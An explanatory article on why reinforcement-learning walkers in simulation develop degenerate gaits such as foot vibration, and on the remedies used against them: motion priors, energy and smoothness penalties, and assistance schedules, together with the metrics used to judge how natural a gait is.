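# Motion imitation priors and naturalness regularizers against degenerate locomotion

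## Why simulated walkers learn degenerate gaits

Engineers and animators often teach a simulated body to walk or run by reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves its numerical score by trial and error. When the score depends only on speed, the controller often learns a degenerate gait, which scores well in a way the designer did not intend, such as by vibrating the feet against the ground. Two kinds of remedy constrain the behavior without changing the simulator. A regularizer is a penalty or constraint that favors some ways of moving without specifying the task, such as a penalty on energy use. A motion prior is a model of plausible movement, learned from recordings of people or animals, that steers the controller toward similar motion.

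Most of this training happens in a physics simulator because hardware is too slow and too fragile. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a real robot, that would take months of continuous operation, with worn parts, falls, and someone to reset the machine. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues ran 5,280 simulated environments in parallel and gathered about 4.2 years of a robot dog's experience in 16 hours on one graphics processor.

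### States, actions and rewards

At each step the policy, or learned controller, receives the state of the body and returns an action. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (Yu, Turk and Liu, 2018) defines the state as the joint positions and velocities, a record of which feet touch the ground, and the target speed. Its action is the torque at every joint. In other systems, such as the one for animated characters in *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the policy chooses target joint angles and a simple feedback controller converts them into torques. The simulator computes the next state, and a reward function scores the step with a single number, $r_t$.

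The policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights that maximize the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting slightly less:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy many times, then shift the policy parameters $\theta$ to make actions with better-than-expected returns more probable. They follow the gradient $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)(R_t - b_t)]$, where $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ just below 1, and $b_t$ is a baseline estimate of that return. The designer must express every preference about the gait through the reward, unless they also change the loss, the actions or the data.

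### What a speed reward leaves open

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) used a classic reward, with a main term proportional to forward velocity, a small penalty on torque, and, for the humanoid, a bonus at every time step for not falling. Escontrela and colleagues instead rewarded their robot for matching a commanded velocity, with a term of the form $\exp(-\|\hat{v} - v\|)$, where $\hat{v}$ is the command and $v$ is the velocity of the robot's base. This term doesn't measure how the legs move, so two gaits that move the base at the same velocity earn the same reward from it, however different they look.

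Many gaits can move a simulated walker forward. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person can travel at two meters per second by jogging, jumping, limping or using a single leg. Animals of one species mostly settle on similar gaits to save energy and avoid falling. A simulated robot may be under much less of that pressure. The two robots in the paper's experiments were abnormally light for their size and had overpowered joints, so the effort required ruled out few gaits.

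Designers usually penalize energy use, but this often fails to help. Yu and colleagues explained that a heavy energy penalty interferes with learning to balance, so designers set its weight too low to have more than a negligible effect on excessive torque. Yu and colleagues also saw that simple rewards produced jerky gaits that were much more energetic than those of animals, and that bodies with perfect left-right symmetry moved asymmetrically. The problem has persisted with later algorithms, and *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) still described jerky, high-energy gaits as the consistent outcome for humanoids trained without an explicit smoothness objective.

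Escontrela and colleagues listed flailing limbs and high-impulse contacts among the typical results of rewarding forward speed. Their own robot dog, trained with only a velocity-tracking reward, learned to move by violently vibrating its feet, though it followed its speed commands accurately.

### An incomplete reward and an inaccurate simulator

Some degenerate gaits would work in the real world but are unwanted, while others work only because the simulated physics is wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects cases of both from researchers who evolve virtual creatures, and classifies the first kind as misspecified fitness functions and the second as exploited bugs. Evolution uses selection instead of gradients, but it depends on a score in the same way.

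Karl Sims's experiments in the 1990s produced degenerate gaits through both a flawed measure and a flawed simulator. He scored land creatures by their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like crawling, and got tall rigid bodies that fell over. The problem was the measure, since a real tower also picks up speed as it topples. Sims fixed it by letting each body settle before scoring began. With his swimmers, the problem was the simulator. It advanced the physics in discrete steps by a simple method whose errors grew with fast motion, and creatures that twitched small body parts quickly gained free energy from those errors, which could not happen in real water.

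A later case from the same collection closely resembles the vibrating robot dog. Cheney and colleagues' soft-robot simulator used a coarser time step for bodies with few cells, so small creatures could sink into the ground between steps. The collision code then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its time step. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 cases from across machine learning, keeps essentially the same division between systems that game a training signal and systems that break the intended constraints of their environment.

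A limp at the commanded speed would survive under exact physics, so it comes from the reward alone, but foot vibration as a means of travel mostly would not. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues traced the gaits in their own baseline to actuator dynamics, joint friction and damping that the simulator left out, and to errors in how it handled the moment when a foot begins to slip. Without these effects, reversing a joint many times a second takes far less effort than on a real machine. Vibration wins both because the simulator turns it into speed and because the reward doesn't depend on how the walker produces that speed.

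One response is to make the simulator more accurate. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured their quadruped's physical parameters, built an accurate model of its motors and simulated the delay in its control loop. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) still names actuator dynamics, communication delay and ground contact as weak points. A second response is to skip simulation, and *STRIDE* (2026) describes a humanoid learning to walk directly on the hardware. Neither response rules out a limp, because the reward is still incomplete even when the physics is perfect. Heess and colleagues instead kept the reward simple and varied the terrain with hurdles, gaps and slopes, because they suspected that odd gaits come partly from overfitting to one setting, which varied terrain would expose.

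### Why a constraint on behavior can block both

The remedies that constrain behavior mostly share one formula. Peng and colleagues divided the reward into a task part, which covers what the character should achieve, and a style part, which covers how it should move. Escontrela and colleagues wrote the sum as

$$r_t = w^g r_t^g + w^s r_t^s$$

where $r_t^g$ is the task reward, $r_t^s$ the style reward, and the two $w$ are fixed weights.

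Take a vibrating gait V and an ordinary gait N. Write $G$ for the task return that each collects and $S$ for the style return. On task reward alone, V wins whenever $G(V) > G(N)$. Under the combined reward, N wins whenever

$$w^s\,[S(N) - S(V)] > w^g\,[G(V) - G(N)]$$

The simulator still computes the same false speed for the vibrating gait, and that speed still counts in $G(V)$, but the gait is no longer the best one available. A constraint can therefore stop a policy from exploiting a contact bug that nobody has found. The inequality also shows that the method could fail if the task reward is raw speed, because a large enough simulator error can exceed any bounded style reward. A reward for matching a commanded speed is capped, so the degenerate gait can earn less extra reward from the error.

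Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2021), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization*, encountered this problem with a small hopping quadruped. Policies could do well in simulation by slamming the feet down, which exploited weaknesses in the contact model and transferred poorly to the robot. Rather than repairing the contact model, the team penalized contact forces above a threshold and rapid changes in torque. When they dropped the real robot from one meter, the estimated impact forces barely exceeded those of its normal half-meter hop. This result cannot be attributed to the penalty alone, because the same stage of training also randomized ground height and friction and replaced the reward for tracking a demonstration with a direct task reward.

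Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, though only in simulation. They trained a biped and a quadruped in the same simulator with the same reward for low energy and torque. In the baseline, an episode ended if the robot strayed too far from the target speed or drifted sideways. In the constrained version, the robot also had to keep its center of mass near the path of a point mass bouncing on a spring leg, a standard simplified model of running. No baseline run looked natural. The team judged from videos that, with the constraint, the quadruped trotted and the biped ran in every training run. Yet the baseline gaits did as well or better on learning speed, robustness and energy per distance, so the team could not have identified them as faulty from its measurements.

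As a side effect, the energy reward in that experiment encouraged a rapid shuffle on nearly straight legs, which used the least energy because the simulated legs had no elastic muscles. A regularizer, too, can push a policy to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator.

### The weights

Only the ratio of the task weight to the style weight affects which policy is best. Escontrela and colleagues set the task weight to 0.35 and the style weight to 0.65. With those weights, a change of gait that loses 0.1 of style reward per step must gain about 0.19 of task reward per step to keep the total reward the same.

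The weight on imitation can be too low or too high. *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023) reports that with a low weight, a simulated humanoid quickly collected the reward for speed but walked unnaturally. With a high weight, it walked well on flat ground but could not adapt to pushes or uneven terrain, which required it to depart from the reference motion.

In practice, each side of the sum has several terms. Hand-built locomotion rewards often have 20 or more terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which argues for adding a term only when training fails without it. *T-GMP* (2026) combines a task reward, a regularization reward for smoothness, a learned style reward and a term for footholds.

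### Where the remedies act

Changing the reward is the most direct intervention. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) uses a reward for walking straight at a set speed, plus an energy term, a survival bonus and little else. Bogdanovic and colleagues' force penalty is also a reward term. Such terms affect the policy through the return, so it can incur a penalty now for more reward later.

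A term in the training loss acts directly on the policy network's outputs rather than through the return. To encourage symmetric gaits, Yu and colleagues considered adding a clinical measure of gait symmetry to the reward. But computing it requires a whole trajectory, so the signal would be delayed and sparse, and the measure means little early in training, before the walker has a regular stride. They instead added a mirror loss to the objective, which penalizes the policy when its actions in a state and in that state's left-right mirror image are not mirror images of each other.

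The designer can also change what the policy commands. In *CPG-RL* (2022), the policy adjusts a central pattern generator, a set of oscillators that produces rhythmic leg motion, instead of setting joint targets directly as usual. Both kinds of policy reached similar returns, but with the same reward, the joint-target policies moved unnaturally and overfitted the simulator's dynamics, while the oscillator-based ones produced natural-looking gaits. A more elaborate reward made the joint-target policies look more natural but reduced their tracking accuracy.

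The last route is to use recorded motion. A policy can track a reference motion pose by pose, or it can earn a style reward from a discriminator, a network trained to tell recorded motion from the policy's own. Both methods act through the reward, as hand-written terms do, but their content comes from recordings. The same idea can also enter training at several places. To encourage symmetry, *STRIDE* adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data without a mirror loss, while Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues used mirrored data and a mirror loss together.

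The value of these remedies depends on whether they remove the degenerate gait, how much they reduce task performance, and what new specification the designer has to supply. A remedy can do well on one of these criteria and poorly on another within a single experiment. Fu and colleagues adjusted the penalties on a simulated humanoid's joints during training and, over three runs, cut joint acceleration by 26 to 32 percent relative to three baseline methods, but episodes became shorter. The policy moved more smoothly by concentrating movement in a few joints and holding the others nearly still, which is not how people walk. The penalty weights also depended on the simulator. Changing the time step alone shifted the joint-acceleration figure almost fivefold, and the improvement disappeared in a second simulator even after the team rescaled the smoothness term.

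## How gait naturalness is measured

A claim that a remedy removed a degenerate gait depends on how researchers measured the gait. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues had to judge from videos because their measurements did not identify the bad gaits. Other teams compute metrics from torques, joint angles and foot contacts, or ask a panel of people to rate clips. Each of these measures omits some aspects of a gait, and some gaits are wrong only in those aspects.

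### Energy and symmetry

The cost of transport is the power a body uses divided by its weight times its speed. The units cancel, so it allows comparisons between robots of different sizes. Escontrela and colleagues calculated a mechanical version from the joints:

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{\sum_j [\tau_j \dot\theta_j]^+}{W \|v\|}$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$, $\dot\theta_j$ its angular velocity, $W$ the robot's weight and $\|v\|$ its speed. The plus sign means that only positive products count, so a joint adds to the total when it drives the motion but not when it brakes. A joint that holds up a load without moving also adds nothing, although a real motor draws current to do so. The value changes with speed, so two gaits need to be compared at the same speed. The formula doesn't include posture, so any gait that takes little positive mechanical work scores well.

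The symmetry index compares a quantity on the left side, $X_L$, with the same quantity on the right, $X_R$:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{2\,|X_L - X_R|}{X_L + X_R}$$

It runs from 0, when the sides are equal, to 2, when one side does nothing. Yu and colleagues used the average joint torque of each leg, but other quantities can give very different results. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, compared 22 adults with a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid running its manufacturer's own walking controller. They calculated one index from the extremes of the joint angles and another from the mechanical work on each side, dividing both by human values to put people and robot on the same scale. At 0.5 meters per second, the robot was about as symmetric as the people on the angle index (0.83 versus 0.81), but its score on the work index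 was about eleven times theirs (3.37 versus 0.31). Because the people also scored above zero on both indices, zero is the wrong target for a natural gait.

Averaging over time removes information about timing, so a body that hops on both legs at once can have the same average torque on each side as one that steps alternately. Similarly, a biped that Yu and colleagues trained with a weak torque penalty walked jerkily and used twice the torque of another policy, yet its symmetry index was better (0.04 against 0.11). A sensible gait can also score poorly on the index. When their humanoid carried ten kilograms in its right hand, it moved more vigorously on the left to compensate.

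The two measures can disagree, as this example with invented numbers shows. A 50-kilogram biped weighs about 500 newtons and travels at 1 meter per second. In an ordinary walk, its joints deliver 100 watts of positive power, with average torques of 21 newton-meters in the left leg and 19 in the right. In a vibrating gait, both feet tap the ground rapidly in unison, and the joints deliver 1,500 watts of positive power, with an average torque of 60 newton-meters in each leg.

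| Invented example | Ordinary walk | Vibrating gait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport | 100 / (500 × 1) = 0.2 | 1,500 / (500 × 1) = 3.0 |
| Symmetry index | 2 × 2 / 40 = 0.1 | 2 × 0 / 120 = 0 |

Symmetry alone would favor the vibrating gait, which is perfectly symmetric, over the walk, which has a slight limp. Cost of transport can be used to detect the vibration, but not a stiff-legged shuffle that needed 80 watts and 15 newton-meters in each leg. The shuffle would have a cost of transport of 0.16 and an asymmetry of 0, both better than the walk's. Such a gait is plausible, since an energy reward produced a very similar shuffle in Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues' simulator.

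### Smoothness

Vibration consists of rapid reversals, and smoothness measures respond to these directly. The simplest are the change in action between consecutive steps, $\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|$, and the joint acceleration, $\|\ddot\theta\|$. Both were penalties in the hand-designed reward that Escontrela and colleagues used as a baseline. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, and a common summary adds up its square over a movement of duration $T$:

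$$J = \int_0^T \left\| \frac{d^3x}{dt^3} \right\|^2 dt$$

where $x$ is the position of a joint or a point on the body. Performing the same movement in half the time multiplies $J$ by 32, so a run looks far worse than a walk unless the analyst corrects for duration and distance. Multiplying by $T^5/A^2$, where $A$ is the distance covered, makes the number free of units and removes this effect.

Spectral arc length uses the shape of the frequency spectrum instead. The analyst takes the speed of some point on the body over time, calculates the magnitude of its Fourier transform, and divides by the value at zero frequency to get $\hat V(\omega)$. The measure is the length of that curve up to a cutoff frequency $\omega_c$, with a minus sign so that higher means smoother:

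$$\text{SAL} = -\int_0^{\omega_c} \sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d\hat V}{d\omega}\right)^2}\, d\omega$$

A tremor adds bumps to the spectrum and lengthens the curve. This measure works best for a single movement, such as reaching for a cup. Walking repeats, which puts peaks in the spectrum at the stride frequency and its multiples, so even a very regular walk produces a longer curve than a single smooth reach.

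The frequency content of the actions is the most direct evidence that a policy reverses its commands many times a second. One summary is the average frequency $\sum_i f_i M_i / \sum_i M_i$, where $M_i$ is the amplitude of the action signal at frequency $f_i$. Comparisons need policies that run at the same rate, because that rate limits the frequencies the signal can represent. Escontrela and colleagues' policy issued 30 commands a second, so its action signal can't represent anything above 15 hertz. The measure also describes the commands, not the body's motion. A fast flutter in the target angles may hardly move a heavy leg, and faulty contact handling can make a body shake even when the commands are smooth.

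Metrics that reward low acceleration and jerk give an excellent score to a body that stands still and a good score to a smooth limp. Natural walking is somewhat rough because each heel strike jolts the leg.

### Distance from recorded motion

With a recording of a person or animal, an analyst can skip the question of what makes a gait natural and measure how far the policy's motion is from the recording. Pose error is the average distance between corresponding joints, after subtracting the position of the root, usually the pelvis:

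$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left\| (x_j - x_{\text{root}}) - (\hat x_j - \hat x_{\text{root}}) \right\|$$

where $N$ is the number of joints, $x_j$ the position of joint $j$ on the simulated body and $\hat x_j$ its position in the recording.

A policy that makes the right movements slightly late would score badly if the analyst compared the two sequences frame by frame. Dynamic time warping therefore matches up the frames first. It finds the matching with the lowest total error, on the condition that neither sequence ever runs backward, and it builds this up one pair at a time:

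$$D(i,k) = e(i,k) + \min\{D(i-1,k),\; D(i,k-1),\; D(i-1,k-1)\}$$

Here $e(i,k)$ is the pose error between frame $i$ of the policy's motion and frame $k$ of the recording, and $D(i,k)$ is the lowest total error up to that pair.

The warping hides errors of rhythm as well as harmless delays. If a walker freezes for half a second in mid-stride, its error barely increases, because all the frozen frames can match a single frame of the recording. Subtracting the root hides whether the body travels, so a character that walks on the spot with sliding feet can match one that moves forward. Averaging over joints dilutes local faults, so with 20 joints, a foot 10 centimeters out of place adds only half a centimeter to the error. *HuBE* (2025), on getting different humanoids to copy human behavior, reports position and orientation errors separately, once for the hands and head and once for all the selected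 body markers. A policy could have low hand and head errors even if its legs moved very oddly.

Fréchet distances need no matching of frames. The analyst converts each clip into a list of features, often with a neural network, and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features across two sets of clips:

$$d^2 = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

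*HuBE* uses a version of this and states its premise that the human motion in the dataset is appropriate. The result applies to a whole set of clips, so a few terrible ones among many good ones may barely change it. It also doesn't reflect anything the features leave out. If the features come from poses sampled ten times a second, the comparison could miss a 20-hertz vibration of the feet.

### Measures from biomechanics

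Several measures used in gait laboratories describe the contact between foot and ground. The duty factor is the fraction of a stride that a foot spends on the ground. For a biped with an even gait, a value above one half means that both feet are down for part of each stride, as in walking, and a value below one half means that there is a flight phase, as in running. Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, programmed a simulated robot the size of a toy poodle to walk with each foot down for 0.3 seconds and up for 0.1, a duty factor of 0.75. Its trot, with 0.2 seconds down and 0.1 up, had a duty factor of 0.67. The two gaits differ more in the order in which the feet land, one after another in the walk and in diagonal pairs in the trot, but the duty factor doesn't measure that order. It also doesn't measure the number of contacts, so one long step and thirty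 short taps can give the same value. Stride time and a count of contacts would distinguish them.

Ground reaction forces, the forces of the ground on the feet, show whether a walker slams its feet down. Measuring them on a real robot requires sensors that the robot may not have. Feng and colleagues had no pressure data from the G1's feet, so they used abrupt changes in ankle angle to find the start of each stride. In simulation the forces are easy to record, but they come from the contact model, which a degenerate gait may be exploiting.

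Another approach compares whole curves. Feng and colleagues stretched every stride to the same length, averaged the strides at each of 28 speeds, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the human and robot curves for joint angle, torque and power. The correlation for hip and knee angles was typically above 0.8. But correlation does not change when one curve is shifted up or down or multiplied by a positive constant, so a knee that bends half as far as a human knee, or a robot in a permanent crouch, can still score 1.

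Comparing joint angles alone can miss large differences in how a gait is powered. The robot's legs moved in a pattern similar to a human's, but the team found that its knees did far more positive work than human knees and its ankles far less. Some of that difference may be reasonable for a machine with rigid motors and no tendons. Biomechanical comparison measures only how human-like a gait is, which is not the same as how natural it is for a different body.

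Feng and colleagues also combined their measures into one cost, where lower is better. It fell from 0.51 at 0.5 meters per second to 0.29 at 1.5. They concluded that testing only at medium or high speed could make a humanoid's gait look better than it is. The exact numbers depend on how the team weighted the terms, for example by dividing the work terms by ten. The people walked on a treadmill and the robot on a floor, which could account for some of the gap.

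### Agreement with human raters

If a natural gait is one that looks right to people, other measures should predict human ratings. The largest set of such ratings for humanoids comes from *Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of humanoid robots, covering 15 kinds of action. The researchers converted every clip into the same plain human body model so that raters couldn't recognize robots by their metal shells. Thirty people scored all the clips from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (completely human-like), and the researchers dropped the five raters who disagreed most with the rest. Walking averaged 3.92 for people and 2.61 for real robots. The gap was wider for running, at 3.73 for people and 1.47 for real robots.

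Raters agree only moderately. The supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test* reports an average rank correlation of 0.52 between one rater's scores and the group's mean scores, or 0.55 without the five outliers. An automatic measure with a correlation of 0.55 with the mean scores would therefore do about as well as a typical rater. All the raters were students and researchers aged 20 to 30.

The conversion to a human body may also hide vibration, the fault that matters most here. The team picked a pose estimator partly because its output was smooth over time, then discarded clips with jitter in the reconstructed poses. This is a sensible way to remove tracking errors, but it could also have smoothed out a robot's real vibration or removed the clips that showed it.

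Few studies appear to have tested the standard automatic measures directly against human ratings. Hafner and colleagues did so with a simulated quadruped that used conventional model-based control rather than a learned policy. Its flexible spine moved according to one of four strategies or stayed fixed. Fifty people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site watched 18 videos, each showing three versions side by side, and picked the most and least natural. The team kept the responses of 49. The fixed spine had the lowest cost of transport but ranked only third for naturalness. Among the four moving spines, the rank correlation between efficiency and naturalness, calculated from the published rankings, was 0 for walking, 0.8 for trotting and 1 for turning. Four strategies are too few for firm conclusions, but the result for walking is a reason to be cautious about using energy as a proxy for natural appearance.

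The same experiment casts doubt on using distance from recorded motion to measure naturalness. Hafner and colleagues expected the strategy derived from real dogs to look the most natural, but it came last. They suspected this was because the robot differed in size and weight from the beagles that supplied the data. Raters also complained that excessive movement looked robotic. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people rated videos of the G1 gesturing along with speech. Human motion retargeted to the robot averaged 2.65 out of 5, while generated motion averaged 3.49. Li and colleagues' simulated clips replayed human recordings retargeted to a humanoid, and the running clips averaged 2.45, compared with 3.73 for people. Retargeting seems able to lose much of what made the original motion look natural, in which case a policy could match its reference motion exactly and still look wrong.

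Some teams now replace human raters with a vision-language model, which takes video and text as input. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge of generated videos of a robot dog. Gemini ranked three video-generation methods in the same order as human evaluators for naturalness and two other qualities, and the paper calls it a reliable proxy. But two random rankings of three methods would match one time in six. Li and colleagues had the same model score individual clips, which is harder, and found it inadequate. A small network they trained on their own ratings did better.

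Any rating also needs a human baseline. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), evaluators chose the more human-like of two videos across four tasks. Videos of real people won 74 percent of their comparisons, the best trained agent won 71 percent, and an agent trained by a standard reinforcement learning method won 14 percent. Without the human figure, the best agent's 71 percent would look mediocre.

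### Scoring a gait by its own training target

A measure that works well on ordinary gaits can fail once someone trains a policy to improve it. Write the measured naturalness of a policy $\pi$ as

$$M(\pi) = Q(\pi) + E(\pi)$$

where $Q$ is how natural the gait really is and $E$ is the measure's error. Among gaits that nobody optimized for $M$, the errors may be small and unrelated to quality, so a high $M$ is good evidence of a high $Q$. Training on $M$ changes this, because an update that raises $E$ by 0.1 earns as much as one that raises $Q$ by 0.1. The search then favors gaits with large errors in their favor, and a high score is weaker evidence than before. In the invented example above, a policy trained only to lower its symmetry index could settle on the vibrating gait and report a perfect result.

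Selecting a policy by its score has a milder version of the same effect. A team that trains twenty policies and presents the one with the best symmetry index has also selected for error in that index. Feng and colleagues suggest using their symmetry measures as training objectives or to choose which policy to deploy, and Li and colleagues propose their learned score as a reward. Both may well improve gaits, but the measure would no longer be an independent test of the improvement.

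A measure can also be too close to the training objective without being identical to it. Yu and colleagues reported average torque, which their reward penalized. For the jerky biped, they had cut the weight on that penalty from 0.4 to 0.1, so higher torque was expected. Their symmetry index was not a reward term, but they calculated it from the same torques that the mirror loss acts on. The cost of transport was a fairer test of Escontrela and colleagues' motion prior, because the motion-prior policy had no energy term while their hand-designed baseline had a torque penalty. The motion-prior policy still used less energy.

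*Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) comes closer to a proper held-out test. It trains a simulated runner with muscles on a minimal task reward, then compares its joint angles, vertical ground forces and activity in 11 muscles with human data. It groups strides by speed. At 4.5 meters per second, close to the simulated runner's top speed, both gaits are roughly steady. At lower speeds the simulated runner is still accelerating, and the human data are a poorer match. All three comparisons use correlations, which could miss a runner that hits the ground twice as hard as a person but with the same timing.

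A sound evaluation of a policy trained on recorded motion would hold out some of the recordings and compute pose error or Fréchet distance against them, with features that were not used in training. It would cover the full range of speeds, including slow walking, and repeat the measurements in a second simulator or on hardware, where a gait that depends on one simulator's contact bug should fail. Raters should see randomly chosen clips, with clips of people mixed in, without knowing which method produced each one. *ECHO-G* hid the methods and shuffled the positions of its videos.

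A classifier could also help check naturalness. *I-Robot* describes one that separates human from humanoid motion by pose alone, using data from 38 humanoid platforms. It might detect harmless signs of a robot body as readily as a bad gait, and it would no longer be an independent check once someone trained a policy to fool it.

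## Energy penalties

Cost of transport describes a finished gait, while an energy penalty uses a similar quantity during training, subtracting from the reward at every step according to how hard the joints work. It is an obvious remedy for degenerate gaits, since vibrating, flailing and stamping all take effort. How well it works depends on which measure of effort the designer penalizes, the size of its weight, and whether the policy can still learn to walk with the penalty.

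### Torque and power

Yu and colleagues penalized the norm of the joint torques, $\|\tau\| = \sqrt{\sum_j \tau_j^2}$. Squaring the norm changes which gait is best. Suppose a joint can supply 10 units of torque on each of ten time steps, or 100 units on one and nothing on the rest. The norm totals 100 either way, but the squared norm totals 1,000 for the steady effort and 10,000 for the burst, so it discourages stamping much more strongly. Both versions penalize a joint for holding up a load without moving, so a crouch incurs a larger penalty than a straight-legged stance.

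A penalty on mechanical power, $\tau_j \dot q_j$, is zero for a motionless crouch. Versions of the penalty differ in how they count the energy absorbed in braking. Suppose a joint delivers 30 joules to drive a leg forward and absorbs 20 joules to brake it. Signed power totals 10 joules, which assumes that all the braking energy returns to the battery. Absolute power totals 50 joules, and positive power alone totals 30.

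*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* uses the signed version in its reward. A policy could exploit this version, because a joint that shakes back and forth without losses absorbs as much energy as it delivers and so receives almost no net penalty. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, used absolute values, reasoning that a motor does not recharge when it brakes. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, added a penalty on positive power only, to avoid discouraging the energy absorption a humanoid needs to steady its torso.

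### The weighting dilemma

In Yu and colleagues' simplest experiment, a 50-kilogram biped without an upper body had to accelerate to 1 meter per second. It earned 4 points per time step for staying up, and lost 3 points for each meter per second of speed error and $w_e$ points per unit of torque. Smaller terms covered posture and sideways drift. With ordinary training, the biped walked jerkily but without falling when $w_e$ was 0.1, and typically stood still or fell over slowly when $w_e$ was 0.4.

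Standing still was probably not the best policy even under the heavy penalty, according to a rough calculation that leaves out posture and drift. Standing still at zero torque earns 4 − 3 = 1 point per step. The economical walk that the team eventually obtained, with an average torque of 2.01, would earn about 4 − 0.4 × 2.01 = 3.2. Even the jerky walk, with an average torque of 5.96, would earn about 1.6.

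The difficulty seems to be getting from standing to walking. Early attempts at stepping use a lot of torque, gain little speed and soon end in a fall, which ends the episode and loses the remaining reward for staying upright. Policy-gradient training improves a policy through small changes, and most small changes to a policy that stands still lower its reward. Lowering the weight on the energy penalty makes early attempts at stepping less heavily penalized, but the resulting gait is jerky.

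### Withdrawing assistance

Yu and colleagues kept the heavy penalty and made the early attempts easier. They attached a virtual assistant to the pelvis, which applied one force to stop the body from drifting sideways and another to bring it up to speed:

$$F_{\text{side}} = -k_p\,y - 0.1\,k_p\,\dot y \qquad\qquad F_{\text{forward}} = k_d\,(\hat v - v)$$

Here $y$ is the sideways position, $v$ the forward speed and $\hat v$ the target speed. The gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ both start at 2,000. With this much help, the policy only has to learn to avoid pitching forward or backward and to keep its torque low. Training then reduces both gains to zero.

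The learner-centered schedule, one of two tried for withdrawing the assistance, adapts to the policy. After each success, it searches five combinations of reductions in the two gains for the largest cut that still leaves the current policy with 60 percent of its original return. The policy then trains at that level until it recovers 80 percent of the original return, and the search repeats. When the assistance is almost gone, a final round of training removes it.

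The environment-centered schedule reduces the two gains in a fixed ratio. Within each simulated run, the assistance weakens every three seconds, so the policy practices with several levels of it. The whole range of levels moves down when the policy can stay balanced for at least six seconds and earn 70 percent of its fully assisted return. The schedule includes the return requirement because a policy could stay balanced by standing still. This schedule needed about half as much data as the learner-centered one, and the team preferred it.

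The results for the walking biped were:

| Training method | Torque weight $w_e$ | Average torque |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance and mirror loss | 0.4 | 2.01 |
| Assistance only | 0.4 | 2.98 |
| Ordinary training | 0.1 | 5.96 |

Training with assistance and the heavy penalty halved the torque relative to training without assistance and with the light penalty. This comparison can't separate the effect of assistance from that of the heavier penalty, because training without assistance under the heavy penalty produced no walking gait to measure. Adding the mirror loss reduced torque by another third in walking, but by only about 8 percent when the same biped ran.

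The form of the assistance mattered. The team first tried to prevent sideways falls by placing a wall on each side of the biped, planning to move the walls apart as it improved. The biped learned to lean on a wall, which reduced its penalty for falling, and it leaned further as the gap widened until it fell. A virtual treadmill, meant to help with forward motion, failed even in the first lesson. The team suspected that keeping up with a moving floor was no easier than walking.

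### Gaits from a power penalty

*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* tested whether an energy term could produce different gaits at different speeds. The robot was the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram robot dog with 12 motors. Its reward was

$$r = -20\,|v_x - \hat v| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^\top \dot q + 20\,\hat v$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, $\omega$ is the turning rate and the last term is a bonus for not falling. A robot that stands still loses $20\hat v$ for missing its target speed and gets $20\hat v$ back for surviving, so it scores about zero at every target. Walking at the right speed earns close to $20\hat v$, minus the energy charge. During training, the robot did first learn to stand still and only later began to move.

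The team trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, with the same settings, on gently uneven ground. For comparison, they ran a conventional controller that used a hand-coded order of footfalls for each gait and did not optimize the motion of the swinging legs for energy.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per meter, learned policy | Energy per meter, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
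| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal pairs | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, all four feet nearly together | 90.7 | 93.9 |

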